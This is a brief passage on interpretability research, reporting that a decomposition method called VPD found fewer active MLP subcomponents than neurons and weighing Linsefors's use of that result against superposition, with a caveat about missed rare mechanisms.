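VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Linsefors, who took part in this work, cites this result as a further reason to doubt superposition in MLP neurons, since one would expect more subcomponents than neurons if the layers were computing many more features than they have neurons. This argument holds only if VPD found all the mechanisms, and rare ones could be missing from a small model or from the decomposition.
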